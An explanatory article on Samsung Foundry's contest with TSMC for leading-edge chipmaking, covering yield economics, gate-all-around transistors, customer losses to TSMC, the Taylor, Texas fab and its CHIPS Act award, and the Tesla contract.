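# Samsung Foundry and its competition with TSMC in leading-edge chipmaking

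## How contract chipmaking works and why yield decides it

Samsung Foundry is the division of South Korea's Samsung Electronics that manufactures chips designed by other companies. It is a distant second to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). These two and Intel are the main companies still competing to make the most advanced logic chips, which compute rather than store data. Since 2022 Samsung has tried to catch up by moving early to a new type of transistor and by building a large factory in Taylor, Texas. Its chances depend heavily on its yield, the share of chips on each silicon wafer that work, and on whether customers trust that figure years before their own chips go into production.

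A foundry is a business that makes chips to other companies' designs, and a fab is a chip factory. Many of a foundry's customers are fabless companies such as Nvidia and Qualcomm, which design chips but own no fabs. The main reason for this split is money. A leading-edge fab costs around $20 billion, according to Wong and Plummer in *Implications of Technology Trends in the Semiconductor Industry*, and few design companies could raise that much or fill the fab with orders if they did. A foundry spreads the cost over many customers. TSMC pioneered the model in 1987 and reported 534 customers and 12,682 different products in its annual report for 2025.

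### Samsung and TSMC as suppliers

TSMC sells no chips under its own name, which it presents as a guarantee that it "never competes with its customers". Samsung offers no such guarantee. Its chip division includes the foundry, one of the world's largest memory businesses, and System LSI, which designs logic chips, including the Exynos processors for phones. Another Samsung division sells phones. So if Qualcomm orders a phone processor from Samsung Foundry, it hands the design to a company that also designs a competing processor.

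In *Spinoff or stay?*, Ahn (2025) cites an unnamed industry source who said fabless companies always worry that their design data could reach competitors through a foundry that also makes its own products. This is a single source, who pointed to no actual leak. Qualcomm has bought from Samsung for years at a time, so the conflict of interest does not rule Samsung out as a supplier. But a customer with two similar offers has a reason to prefer the supplier with no products of its own.

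In *Win-win alliance between Tesla and Samsung strengthens chip and foundry ambitions*, Tsai and Hsiao estimated in August 2025 that at least half of the demand for Samsung's foundry came from Samsung's own chips.

Samsung's structure also lets memory profits pay for foundry losses. Samsung does not publish the foundry's results separately, but on its October 2025 earnings call, which Financial News' *Samsung Electronics* (2025) covers, management said that fuller use of its advanced production lines and cost cuts had narrowed the losses. Their size is known only from outside estimates, which combine the foundry with System LSI. For the first quarter of 2025, Ahn's industry sources put memory's operating profit at about 3 trillion won and the combined loss of the other two at about 2 trillion. For the third quarter of 2026, the Newsway reporter 고 (2026), in *메모리 홀로 110조···삼성전자 107조 영업익의 그림자*,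 gives estimates of around 110 trillion won for memory and a loss of about 1.5 trillion (roughly $1.1 billion) for the other two. These add up to slightly more than the 106.5 trillion won that Samsung reported for the whole chip division, so they are rough.

The combined loss of Samsung's two logic businesses shrank a little, while memory profit grew more than thirtyfold as AI data centres bought up supply. That loss equalled about two-thirds of memory profit in early 2025, but only between 1 and 2 percent by autumn 2026. By then the consumer electronics business, whose earnings had also helped to pay for the foundry in earlier years, was losing money too. The chip division earned nearly all of the group's 107.4 trillion won profit (Xinhua, *Samsung Electronics posts record Q3 profit, revenue on surging chip demand*, 2026), while the phone and network business lost 600 billion won (박, *삼성전자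 DX, 두 분기 연속 적자…스마트폰 6천억원·가전 2천억원 손실*, iNews24, 2026).

Yang Guang-lei, a former research director at TSMC who later advised Intel's foundry, thinks the subsidy harms Samsung's foundry. Yang told Park (2026), in *Samsung foundry must spin off to succeed, former TSMC executive says*, that the memory boom removes any pressure to change, that foundry staff at Samsung feel like second-class citizens, and that the unit should become a separate company. Lee Jong-hwan, a professor of system semiconductor engineering at Sangmyung University, agrees with the separation in principle but told Ahn that it would be meaningless while the foundry loses money. A unit that loses money every quarter could not finance $20 billion fabs on its own, even if independence improved its culture. Samsung's chair, Lee Jae-yong, said in October 2024 that the company was not interested in a spin-off.

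### Node names and transistors

Foundries sell their manufacturing technology in generations, called process nodes, with names such as 5nm, 3nm and 2nm. The leading edge is the newest one or two nodes in volume production. The number in the name is no longer an actual measurement in nanometres. Wong and Plummer describe node names as umbrella terms for successive upgrades, kept in use mainly for marketing, and warn against comparing them between companies. For example, Intel's 10nm process was roughly equivalent to TSMC's or Samsung's 7nm. Within one company's range, a smaller number still means that more transistors fit in the same area. But Samsung's 3nm and TSMC's 3nm are different technologies that use different kinds of transistor.

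A transistor is a switch in which the voltage on an electrode, the gate, controls whether current flows through a strip of silicon, the channel. In older, flat transistors, the gate lay only on top of the channel. As engineers made channels shorter, the electric field from the far end began to reach in underneath, where the gate had least control. Current then leaked through transistors that were meant to be off, wasting power and heating the chip. FinFETs reduce this leakage by standing the channel up as a thin fin, with the gate over three of its sides. In a gate-all-around (GAA) transistor, the channel is a stack of thin horizontal sheets, and the gate surrounds each sheet on all four sides. With no side exposed to stray fields, the gate can cut the current off more completely, even when the channel is very short. GAA transistors are harder to make, however, because the fab has to etch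 away the material between the sheets and fill the tiny gaps with gate material. Samsung, which calls its version MBCFET, adopted GAA in 2022 with its first 3nm process, SF3E, while TSMC kept FinFETs at 3nm and switched to GAA at 2nm.

### The arithmetic of yield

A die is one chip cut from a wafer, and yield is the share of dies on the wafer that work. Processing a wafer takes hundreds or thousands of steps and costs the foundry about the same whether 50 or 500 of its dies work. The customer pays for the defective dies if the foundry charges by the wafer, while the foundry bears that cost if it charges by the good die.

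The simplest yield model assumes that chip-killing defects land on the wafer at random and independently of each other. Call their average number per square centimetre the defect density, D. A die of area A then catches A × D defects on average, and the Poisson distribution (the standard formula for counts of rare, independent events) gives the probability that it catches none:

Y = exp(−A × D)

Large dies have much lower yields than small ones because yield falls exponentially with area. A die of 4 square centimetres works only if all four of its quarters are free of defects, so its yield is that of a 1-square-centimetre die raised to the fourth power.

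Suppose a finished 12-inch wafer costs $20,000, a round number used for illustration. Excluding the incomplete dies around its edge, it holds about 640 dies of 1 square centimetre, about the size of a phone's main processor, or 143 dies of 4 square centimetres, a size typical of large AI and server chips.

| Die area | Defects per cm² | Yield | Good dies per wafer | Cost per good die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
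| 1 cm² | 0.60 | 55% | 352 | $57 |
| 4 cm² | 0.60 | 9% | 13 | $1,540 |
| 1 cm² | 0.22 | 80% | 512 | $39 |
| 4 cm² | 0.22 | 41% | 59 | $340 |

At the higher defect density, the phone chip costs $18 more, which a phone maker might accept in exchange for a discount or a second supplier. The large chip costs four and a half times as much as it does at the lower density. A customer that wants a million of the large dies also needs about 77,000 wafers at 9% yield, compared with about 17,000 at 41%. A yield reported for a phone chip is therefore weak evidence of how the same process would do on a large AI chip, and a press report that "the 2nm yield" is 55% or 60% is hard to interpret without the die area.

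The simple formula, however, underestimates yield on large dies. *Statistical Yield Modeling for IC Manufacture* calls its predictions for them "badly pessimistic", because real defects cluster. Several defects on the same die ruin only that one die and leave others clean. The usual correction is the negative binomial model, which *Chiplet Actuary* (2022) uses in the form Y = (1 + A × D / c)^(−c), where a smaller c means stronger clustering. With c set at 3 (again for illustration), a process that yields 55% on the small die yields about 15% on the large one instead of 9%, and a process that yields 80% on the small die yields about 45% on the large one instead of 41%. Each working large die would still cost about three times as much on the first process as on the second.

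*CATCH* (2025), a cost model for chips built from several dies, counts only the critical area, the part of the die where a defect causes a fault. This matters for estimating D, but the large die is still at a disadvantage as long as the critical share is the same for both sizes.

What helps a good deal more is designing the chip to survive its defects. AI processors contain many copies of the same block, and the designer can include spares, or switch off the faulty copies and sell the chip with fewer working. Suppose 16 identical blocks fill the 4-square-centimetre die and the customer accepts up to two dead ones. Under the simple formula the share of saleable dies goes from 9% to about 61% at the higher defect density, and from 41% to about 95% at the lower. Real chips do worse than this, since they also contain circuitry that has no duplicate, and spare blocks take up area of their own.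 (It also means that "9%" and "61%" could both be honest descriptions of the same wafer, depending on what one counts as working.)

The other way to limit yield loss is to split the chip into several smaller dies, or chiplets, in one package. In the model from *Lifecycle Cost-Effectiveness Modeling for Redundancy-Enhanced Multi-Chiplet Architectures* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), going from 24 to 48 processor cores on a single die raises cost by more than 300%, mostly through lost yield, while scaling up to six chiplets raises it by 100%. Packaging the chiplets also introduces defects.

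### Why a design cannot simply move

A customer unhappy with its yield cannot send the same design files to another foundry, because each foundry has its own design rules. These set the minimum width of wires, the minimum spacing between shapes and which arrangements the process can print. Engineers have to redraw the physical layout to the new rules and then check again that signals arrive on time, because the transistors behave differently. At 3nm, even the basic structure of the transistor differs, since Samsung uses GAA transistors and TSMC uses FinFETs.

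Chip designers also license ready-made circuit blocks that are, in Wong and Plummer's words, "known to function correctly". If a block works on TSMC's process, its supplier still has to adapt it and prove it again on Samsung's, and will do that sooner for a foundry with many customers than for one with few. Industry experts cited in Tom's Hardware's *Samsung's foundry customers reportedly flock to TSMC* urged Samsung to build up its stock of such design assets and services. After this porting work, the chip needs a new tape-out, the point at which the finished design goes to the fab, with new masks (the stencils that print this one design), new test wafers and usually some errors to correct.

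*The Competitive Landscape in the Global Semiconductor Foundry Industry* (Bajarin, 2023) reports an estimate that a major customer would need more than a year to port its designs to Intel, even if everything goes well. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said on the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that it takes two to three years to prepare a product for an advanced technology, then one or two more to bring it to full volume. Wei was answering a question about competition from Intel and had an incentive to make switching sound slow. The two figures are compatible, though, because Bajarin's covers only the port and Wei's covers everything from first preparation to mass production.

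Customers who leave are therefore slow to come back. Bajarin notes that companies rarely change foundry midway through a product's life, so a foundry gets roughly one chance per chip generation. By the next generation, the customer's engineers know the other foundry's design rules and have built up more proven design blocks there. Large companies can afford to maintain designs at two foundries and use one to bargain with the other, but Tom's Hardware points out that this may cost too much for small fabless companies.

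The customer also has to choose a foundry years before it sees a production yield on its own chip, so it must rely on a forecast, and its best evidence is how the foundry's last forecasts turned out. Samsung can offer a lower price per wafer, but that may not make up for a low yield. In the example above, at 9% yield against 41%, each working large chip would still be more than twice as expensive even if the wafer were half the price. A foundry with fewer orders also runs fewer wafers through its newest process, which gives it fewer chances to find the causes of defects.

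## The first gate-all-around chips and the customers who left, 2015 to 2024

In 2015 Samsung was briefly ahead of TSMC. Its first FinFET process, labelled 14nm, reached the market before TSMC's 16nm equivalent, and Apple split production of the iPhone 6s processor, the A9, between the two foundries. The teardown firm Chipworks found both versions in otherwise identical phones. Samsung's measured 96 square millimetres and TSMC's 104.5, as Smith (2015) reported in *Apple's A9 SoC Is Dual Sourced From Samsung & TSMC*, which suggests that Samsung packed its transistors more tightly. Apple did not explain why it used both foundries, which required it to tape the chip out twice, an expense few other companies would accept. Smith speculated that one fab had trouble with yield, or that Apple wanted a faster start or did not want to give one foundry too much power. User data suggested a roughly even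 split, according to MacRumors' *TSMC's A9 Chip Outperforming Samsung's in Early iPhone 6s Battery Benchmarks* (2015). The two versions ran at about the same speed, but TSMC's had better battery life in early tests.

Samsung made Qualcomm's Snapdragon 845, but Qualcomm moved to TSMC for the 855 and 865, then returned to Samsung for the 888 and the 8 Gen 1, according to PhoneArena's *Thanks to poor yields, Samsung reportedly loses Snapdragon manufacturing business to TSMC*. In 2020 Nvidia had Samsung make its RTX 30 gaming chips on a process called 8N, but kept the GA100, the data-centre chip of the same generation, at TSMC (PC Gamer, *Nvidia confirms Samsung 8nm process for RTX 3090, RTX 3080*). So in 2021 Samsung was making flagship products for two of the largest fabless companies, all of them using FinFET transistors.

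### The bet on gate-all-around

FinFETs were becoming hard to shrink. A fin has to be thinner to keep control of a shorter channel and taller to carry enough current, but tall, thin fins are hard to make without them falling over. Designers can increase the current only by adding whole fins, which take up area. With nanosheets, they can instead choose the width of the sheets, wide for speed or narrow for low power. According to McLellan (2019), in *Samsung's 3nm GAA Process*, Samsung compared wires and sheets, both upright and flat, and chose flat sheets because wires carried too little current and upright sheets were too hard to build into the process.

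Samsung had presented the technology in December 2018 at IEDM, the main engineering conference on transistors. In its paper, Samsung described three stacked sheets per transistor and called the design highly manufacturable because it reused about 90 percent of the FinFET process (Clarke, in *Samsung makes 3nm gate-all-around CMOS*). Samsung also showed a working block of SRAM, the memory built into processors, which it later used to find and fix yield problems.

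Samsung reasoned that it could not catch TSMC by taking the same steps later. SemiAnalysis' *Samsung Foundry 3nm Gate All Around Process Node, 3GAE, Delayed* (2021) calls GAA a moonshot and contrasts it with TSMC's steady work on materials and lithography. If GAA worked, Samsung would have years of production experience with it by the time TSMC switched at 2nm. But Samsung risked having to debug a new transistor while TSMC sold chips with a mature one.

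Samsung soon fell behind its 2019 schedule, which promised customer tape-outs in 2020 and volume production in late 2021. The advertised gains over 7nm also shrank, from 35 percent more speed to 10 percent and from 45 percent less area to 25 percent, although SemiAnalysis acknowledged that Samsung might have switched to a newer process as its baseline. SemiAnalysis expected a 3nm Exynos phone chip in late 2023 at the earliest, which was too optimistic by well over a year.

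### How a nanosheet transistor is made

Mukesh and Zhang (2022), in *A Review of the Gate-All-Around Nanosheet FET Process Opportunities*, set out the sequence:

1. The fab grows alternating layers of silicon and silicon-germanium on the wafer. The silicon layers will become the channels. The silicon-germanium only holds their places.
2. An etch cuts the stack into narrow strips, and the fab lays a temporary gate across them.
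3. A sideways etch eats a small notch into the end of each silicon-germanium layer. The fab fills the notches with insulator to form the inner spacers, which will keep the gate apart from the source and drain, the terminals at the two ends of the channel.
4. The fab grows the source and drain on the exposed ends of the silicon sheets.
5. It removes the temporary gate and then dissolves the remaining silicon-germanium. This step, called channel release, leaves the silicon sheets hanging between source and drain.
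6. It coats every sheet with a thin insulator and fills the gaps with gate metal.

Things can go wrong at each stage. More germanium makes the sacrificial layers easier to remove cleanly, but it also strains the silicon and can cause crystal defects. If the walls of the strip are not vertical, the sheets have different widths, and each behaves as a slightly different transistor. A badly shaped notch can let the release etch break through to the source or drain, where the gate metal makes contact and shorts the transistor. Semiconductor Engineering's *What's Different About Next-Gen Transistors* describes all of these problems and cites Nicolas Loubet of IBM, who says the process can tolerate losing about half a nanometre of silicon during release.

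*Influence of Device Structure and Manufacturing Thermal Budget on Channel Release Module* (Fudan University, 2026) shows how tight the margin is in test stacks with silicon sheets 10nm thick and 25, 50 or 80nm wide. After 50 seconds of etching, the gas had removed all the silicon-germanium between the narrowest sheets but not between the wider ones. After 100 seconds it had cleared them all, but the narrow sheets had lost nearly 1nm from each face at the centre, about a fifth of their thickness in total, and the widest half as much. In stacks heated to 700°C beforehand, germanium had spread into the silicon and the etch ran slower, leaving residue where unheated stacks were almost clean. These were laboratory structures and Samsung's recipe is not public, but any fab that puts wide and narrow sheets on the same wafer has to clear the wide ones without thinning the narrow ones too much.

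That matters for Samsung because adjustable width was one of its selling points. In a paper on SF3, its second 3nm process, for the 2023 VLSI Symposium (another chip engineering conference), Samsung advertised different sheet widths within the same type of cell. Cells are the small standard circuits from which designers assemble a chip. Shilov (2023), in *Samsung to Unveil Refined 3nm and Performance-Enhanced 4nm Nodes at VLSI Symposium*, took the wording as a hint that the first process, SF3E, could not do this. If so, SF3 may have had better specifications but been harder to make, although no published evidence ties its yield problems to this step.

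Sheets that come out slightly thin also cause losses that the random-defect formula leaves out. Every transistor on the die may switch, yet the chip runs too slowly or uses too much power to sell. Engineers call the share of chips that meet the speed and power limits parametric yield.

### What Samsung announced and what it shipped

On 30 June 2022, Samsung announced that it had begun initial production of 3nm gate-all-around chips at Hwaseong, south of Seoul. It promised up to 45 percent less power, 23 percent more performance and 16 percent less area than its 5nm process, and up to 50 percent less power, 30 percent more performance and 35 percent less area with the second generation. Chip designers normally can't get the full power and speed gains together, but they can choose one or take a smaller amount of each. Samsung began 3nm production about six months before TSMC.

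The first customer was a Chinese company that designs Bitcoin-mining chips, according to TheElec (Jang 2022, *Samsung starts production of 3nm chips with GAA tech*). TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart, later found the process in the Whatsminer M56S++, a mining machine made by the Chinese company MicroBT (*Samsung's Groundbreaking 3nm GAA Process*). This was commercial production, but mining chips are the most forgiving kind to make. They are small and repeat one simple circuit many times, and each machine holds so many that one weak chip matters little. A phone processor is a larger die that combines processor cores, graphics, a lot of SRAM and often a modem, and most of it has to work. Shilov noted in May 2023 that nobody had announced a complex processor on SF3E. By that September, Apple was selling phones with a 3nm processor made by TSMC.

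The SF3 paper claimed that the new process was 22 percent faster or used 34 percent less power than Samsung's 4nm FinFET process, with 21 percent less area for logic. Those gains would have been useful in phone chips if Samsung could make enough of them.

### Reported 3nm yields and the Exynos 2500

Press reports of low 3nm yields were circulating by April 2022, before production started, according to Android Central's *Samsung's new 3nm process promises better performance in a smaller footprint* (2022). Yield figures appeared later, first in Korean media, and none came from Samsung. English-language outlets then repeated them. TrendForce's *Samsung's 3nm Yield Reportedly Below 20%, Struggling for Mass Production* (2024) cites ZDNet Korea, SamMobile (2024) cites Business Korea, and 9to5Google (2025) cites ChosunBiz. Wccftech relies on a blogger's digest of Korean articles.

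| Date of figure | Process or chip | Reported yield | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | Exynos 2500, on SF3 | Below 10% | ZDNet Korea, via TrendForce |
| June 2024 | Exynos 2500, on SF3 | Just under 20% | ZDNet Korea, via TrendForce |
| September 2024 | "3nm" | 20% (TSMC: about 80%) | Business Korea, via SamMobile |
| November 2024 | SF3E | 50–60% | Korean articles, via Wccftech |
| November 2024 | SF3 | 20% | Korean articles, via Wccftech |
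| May 2025 | "3nm" | 50% (TSMC: 90%) | ChosunBiz, via 9to5Google |

The table seems to show SF3 stuck at 20 percent for half a year, but journalists may have kept repeating one number. The 50 percent figure from May 2025 may reflect an improvement in SF3 or repeat the older SF3E figure. Comparing SF3E with SF3 is also weak evidence, because the known SF3E product is a small mining chip and the SF3 figures seem to refer to a phone processor.

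Even so, the reports agree that SF3's yield was far below what Samsung needed. ZDNet Korea's report put the threshold for mass production at about 60 percent, which Samsung hoped to reach about four months later, by October 2024. Under the simple yield formula, going from 20 to 60 percent means eliminating about two-thirds of killer defects, whatever the die size.

Samsung's choice of chips for its own phones is better evidence than any of the percentages. The company had wanted to use the Exynos 2500 in the Galaxy S25 of early 2025 but used Qualcomm's Snapdragon 8 Elite in every model, most likely because the foundry could not make enough of its own chip (SamMobile, November 2024). Samsung did use SF3 for a smartwatch chip, the Exynos W1000, which TechInsights examined in *Samsung SF3 (2nd Gen 3nm GAA) Process*. The Exynos 2500 arrived in the summer of 2025, three years after the Hwaseong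 announcement, in a lower-volume folding phone, the Galaxy Z Flip 7. It was the first smartphone chip on Samsung's 3nm process, according to TechInsights' *Samsung Foundry Challenges Limit Exynos 2500 to Flip 7* (2025). In the meantime, TSMC had made the main chip for Samsung's best-selling flagship, because Qualcomm was by then using TSMC for all its top Snapdragons.

### Four departures

Apple gave the A10, the iPhone 7's processor, to TSMC alone in 2016, likely because of packaging. Phone processors normally sit on a small circuit board called a substrate. TSMC's InFO method replaced the substrate with thin wiring built directly onto the chip. According to MacRumors' *How TSMC Won Back Exclusivity With Apple for the A10 Chip* (2016), TSMC said InFO increased speed by 20 percent, made the package 20 percent thinner and improved thermal performance by 10 percent. A new process node would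 have brought about the same speed gain, but neither foundry had one ready. Apple also had to design the chip and its package together, which made a second foundry impractical. Apple gave no reason for its choice, and yield plays no part in this explanation.

**Nvidia** took longer to leave. In October 2020, weeks after the RTX 30 launch, the Taiwanese trade paper DigiTimes reported that Nvidia would move some of these chips to TSMC's 7nm process. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reportedly Moving Ampere to 7 nm TSMC in 2021* (2020) suggested that TSMC now had spare capacity, or had cut its price after seeing that Nvidia really would use Samsung. By July 2021, Taiwan's Commercial Times was reporting that TSMC would make the whole next gaming generation (Tyson, *Nvidia Lovelace GPUs booked in as TSMC 5nm parts*, 2021), and in 2022 it did.

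The obvious complaint about the Samsung-made chips was their power use. The top RTX 30 cards drew up to 350 watts, while AMD's rival cards, with chips from TSMC, stayed near 300, and AMD was slightly ahead in efficiency for the first time in a decade. Chips and Cheese's *Nvidia's Ampere & Process Technology* (2021) leaves open whether Samsung's process was to blame, because Nvidia's design could also have been at fault. The TSMC process Nvidia used for its next generation, Ada Lovelace, was more expensive, but it let Nvidia fit 50 percent more cores into its top chip on a die of similar size (Gwennap, *Nvidia Ada Doubles GPU Performance*). SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia Ada Lovelace Leaked Specifications, Die Sizes, Architecture, Cost, And Performance Analysis* judged that the density justified the price, and its sources put TSMC's parametric yield slightly above that of Samsung's much older 8nm process.

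Yield mattered most in Qualcomm's case. In early 2022 TheElec reported that only about 35 percent of the Snapdragon 8 Gen 1 dies made on Samsung's 4nm process worked, and that the yield for Samsung's own Exynos 2200 was even lower. One source said that Qualcomm's chip did better because Qualcomm had sent an executive and engineers to help at Samsung's production site. Chips were scarce worldwide and Qualcomm could not wait, so it gave TSMC part of the 4nm work and all of its next 3nm phone processor. Samsung opened an audit of the foundry, which had failed to deliver the volumes that Qualcomm and Samsung's own phone division needed. Kyung Kye-hyun, who ran the chip business, said that yields were stabilising (KitGuru's *Nvidia to use TSMC for all new GPUs this year* (2022)).

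The TSMC version, the Snapdragon 8+ Gen 1, came out in May 2022. Smith (2022), in *Qualcomm Announces Snapdragon 8+ Gen 1*, describes it as essentially the same chip moved to another foundry. Qualcomm claimed 30 percent better power efficiency at equal clock speed and about 15 percent lower power in everyday use. The figures come from the company selling the chip, but because the design barely changed, they are the closest thing to a controlled comparison of the two foundries. Seven years earlier, the Samsung and TSMC versions of Apple's A9 had performed about the same. Qualcomm also faced competition from MediaTek, whose flagship phone chip was already made on TSMC's 4nm process.

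**Google** built the first four generations of its Tensor phone chip with Samsung, on modified Exynos designs, and moved to TSMC's 3nm process with the Tensor G5 in August 2025 (Seed, *5 reasons why Google Tensor G5 is a game-changer for Pixel*, 2025). The Information reported in July 2023 that Google had already chosen TSMC (SiliconANGLE, *Google's first fully custom Pixel smartphone chip delayed until 2025*, 2023). An earlier Google design, Redondo, was also meant for TSMC and had missed a deadline for trial production in 2022 (SamMobile, 2023). Google was therefore planning to use TSMC about two years before anyone published a yield for SF3, so the dates do not fit Business Korea's September 2024 explanation, which blamed Samsung's "low" and "unstable" 3nm yield.

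Google also left because it wanted a fully custom chip and was unhappy with how hot the Exynos-based Tensors ran. According to a later report by the Korean outlet The Bell, summarised in 9to5Google's *Google's switch to TSMC for Pixel 10 chip was a 'shock'* (2025), Samsung also lacked the ready-made design blocks that Google needed as its requirements grew. Samsung reviewed the loss internally, and staff called it "the Google incident". Packaging mattered again as well. Shipping records from 2024 listed Tensor G5 samples with a version of InFO (TechNode's *Google chooses TSMC for Tensor G5 processor in next-gen Pixel 10 smartphones* (2024)). InFO had probably won Apple's order eight years before.

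### Was it the yield?

Apple left Samsung's 14nm process, Nvidia its 8nm process and Qualcomm its 4nm process, all of which used FinFETs. Google decided to leave before SF3 existed as a product. Poor yield on the new GAA process therefore cannot have driven these four customers away. Poor yield on the older processes is a good explanation for Qualcomm's departure and a minor one for Nvidia's, but there is no sign that it influenced Apple.

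Power efficiency is the most common reason given for customers leaving, and comes up in the accounts of Nvidia, Qualcomm and Google. It is partly the same problem as yield. A process with too much variation produces more dead chips and more leaky ones, and the customer may have to raise the voltage so that enough of them run at full speed. Fixing one problem will often improve the other, so poor efficiency and low yield shouldn't be counted as two separate failures.

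Distrust of Samsung as a competitor may have made it easier for customers to leave, but it does not explain why they left when they did. Apple, Qualcomm and Google already competed with some part of Samsung when they placed their orders. Even in 2022, Qualcomm kept a 7nm radio chip at Samsung and promised more work. Nvidia, which has much less to fear from Samsung's products, also left.

TSMC's shortage of 3nm capacity should have helped Samsung. Apple reportedly took 90 percent of TSMC's 3nm output in 2023, and in 2024 TSMC more than tripled that capacity and still could not meet demand, according to TrendForce. A working second source would have picked up the excess orders. The four customers had left Samsung before its 3nm yields became a problem, but the poor yields gave no one a reason to come back. In September 2024 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, praised TSMC's "agility" and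 hinted that Nvidia could use other suppliers if it had to (The Korea Times' *Samsung in urgent need of boosting foundry yield for AI processors* (2024)). At the time, the only 3nm chips Samsung was publicly known to have made were for Bitcoin miners and its own watches.

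## The Pyeongtaek and Taylor fabs and the Tesla contract, 2021 to 2026

Samsung's foundry needed factory space as well as a better process to win large orders again, and at Pyeongtaek, Samsung's biggest site, it shares that space with the memory business. The site, south of Seoul, has a row of large fabs numbered P1 to P5. P1 opened in 2017 and makes memory. P2 followed in 2020 with DRAM, the working memory in phones and computers, and Samsung then added flash storage and a 5nm foundry line. P3 started with flash in 2022, and Samsung planned DRAM and foundry lines there too. Samsung is reportedly installing an HBM4 line at P4, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung's fab roadmaps examined*, published in August 2026. HBM (high-bandwidth memory) is a stack of DRAM chips that sits beside an AI processor, and HBM4 is the newest generation in volume production. Samsung had halted construction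 of P5 but is now reviving it to meet AI demand for memory, at a reported total cost of nearly 90 trillion won (roughly $65 billion).

Samsung has much more reason to give new fab space to memory than to its foundry, because memory earns enormous profits while the foundry loses money. *Samsung Electronics to break ground on 2nd fab in Taylor* (Nam, 2026) reports that Samsung said on its July 2026 earnings call that memory agreements lasting more than five years would soon take up at least 60 percent of its production capacity. Samsung did not expect the industry's supply to grow much before 2028, because a new fab takes more than three years to build and bring into production. It therefore can't easily convert memory lines to foundry use, although it said on the same call that its advanced foundry capacity was growing more slowly than demand.

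Memory also brings work to the foundry. Each Samsung HBM4 stack sits on a base die, a logic chip that the foundry makes on its 4nm process. Base dies help fill the 4nm lines, which were almost fully used by December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Samsung Sets Taylor Fab 1 Start by End of 2026* (2026). But they leave less room for outside customers. Samsung planned its Texas fabs for logic chips, so the foundry would not have to compete with memory for space there.

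### Taylor and the case for subsidising it

In November 2021 Samsung chose Taylor, a small city near Austin, for a $17 billion foundry fab. It began construction in 2022 and aimed to open the fab in the second half of 2024, according to Free Press Journal's *Samsung's Texas Chip Plant To Begin Trial Operations In December* (2026), citing The Korea Herald. Meanwhile, the US government was deciding how to spend tens of billions of dollars on chip factories under the CHIPS Act.

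*Sustaining U.S. Competitiveness in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Hunt, 2022), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argued for giving Samsung part of that money. It estimated that Taiwan had about 85 percent of the world's 5nm foundry capacity, South Korea 15 percent and the United States none. In a conflict with China over Taiwan, the US would probably lose access to the Taiwanese share. An appendix that counts 4nm and 5nm capacity together gives Taiwan 67 percent and South Korea 31 percent. Samsung looks like a more substantial alternative on that count, but almost all of the capacity was still in East Asia.

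Hunt wanted at least $23 billion of the money to go to four leading-edge fabs, enough to meet US demand until about 2027. The brief assigns one to Intel, one to Samsung and two to TSMC, because the companies use different design rules and their fabs are therefore not interchangeable. Hunt based the split roughly on Americans' existing purchases of leading-edge chips, of which 25 percent came from Intel, 20 percent from Samsung and 55 percent from TSMC.

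Samsung's 20 percent is an estimate of its share of the leading-edge chips that American consumers and businesses bought in 2021, wherever they were made. Of 265 million chips, Samsung accounted for 35 million in smartphones and 18 million in tablets, but none in PCs, games consoles or servers. Counting units also makes a phone-chip maker's share look larger, because a server chip can use several times as much silicon as a phone chip.

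The estimate is out of date, because TSMC now makes the main chips in Samsung's own flagship phones and in Google's Pixels. Samsung's share of American purchases must have fallen a lot, though nobody seems to have repeated the calculation. Under Hunt's rule, a much smaller share would no longer justify a whole fab.

A government could still pay for Taylor to create a second supplier, but chip designs are not interchangeable between Samsung and TSMC. In an emergency, Taylor could not make an Nvidia processor designed only for TSMC. It would protect the companies that had already prepared their designs for Samsung, but those companies were leaving Samsung in 2022.

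### The award and the stall

The Commerce Department, which ran the programme, offered Samsung up to $6.4 billion in April 2024. The preliminary, non-binding terms, published by NIST, the department's standards agency, covered two Taylor fabs for 4nm and 2nm chips, a research fab, a packaging plant and an expansion of Samsung's older site in Austin. In return, Samsung was expected to invest more than $40 billion. It also planned to claim a tax credit of up to 25 percent on qualifying investment, which could be worth more than the grant. Any award would depend on Samsung reaching agreed milestones.

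Construction at Taylor stalled through 2024 and into 2025. Tom's Hardware cites reports that attributed the delay to a lack of committed customers and poor yields on the process planned for the fab. As the project shrank, Commerce cut the final award to at most $4.745 billion, 26 percent less than the April offer, and the investment linked to it fell to a little over $37 billion. The department's job forecasts fell from 17,000 in construction and 4,500 in manufacturing to about 12,000 and 3,500. Texas added roughly $250 million in September 2025.

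Hunt had estimated that attracting one leading-edge fab would take $3 billion to $5 billion in government incentives, and Samsung's plans at the time appeared to depend on federal money. But construction slowed even though Samsung had a $6.4 billion grant offer, which suggests that customers mattered more. A grant lowers the cost of building a fab but doesn't bring in orders, and an idle, fully equipped fab would have cost Samsung far more than an unfinished building.

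The delay gave Samsung time to change what the fab would make. Its early plans centred on 4nm, which would have been well behind the leading edge by 2026. Hunt had warned that a 3nm fab would no longer be leading-edge by 2025 and suggested aiming the subsidies at later nodes. Samsung now plans to install SF2P+, a third-generation version of its 2nm process. Changing the plan was probably cheaper before the equipment arrived than after, but it meant starting up a new fab, with a new workforce, on Samsung's least proven technology.

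### What Tesla signed

On 28 July 2025 Samsung disclosed in a regulatory filing a foundry contract worth 22.8 trillion won ($16.5 billion), running to the end of 2033. It did not name the customer. Elon Musk soon identified the customer as Tesla and wrote on X that Samsung's new Texas fab would be dedicated to AI6, a future generation of the processor Tesla designs for self-driving. He called the $16.5 billion a bare minimum and said actual output would probably be several times higher.

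Musk said that Samsung had agreed to let Tesla help make production more efficient, and that he would walk the production line himself. It is unusual for a customer to be this involved, but Qualcomm had earlier sent help to Samsung's production site for the Snapdragon 8 Gen 1. Tesla does not own any part of the fab.

The contract averages about $2 billion a year over its term, roughly 15 percent of Samsung Foundry's annual revenue at its mid-2026 rate. The payments will not be even, and if most of them come from 2028 onwards, the average from then is closer to $2.75 billion a year. At an illustrative $20,000 per wafer, that pays for about 11,500 wafers a month. Tom's Hardware reports that Samsung's goal for Taylor is around 50,000 wafer starts a month, so Tesla's minimum would fill less than a quarter of the fab. To fill the rest, Samsung needs either the much larger orders that Musk predicted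 or other customers.

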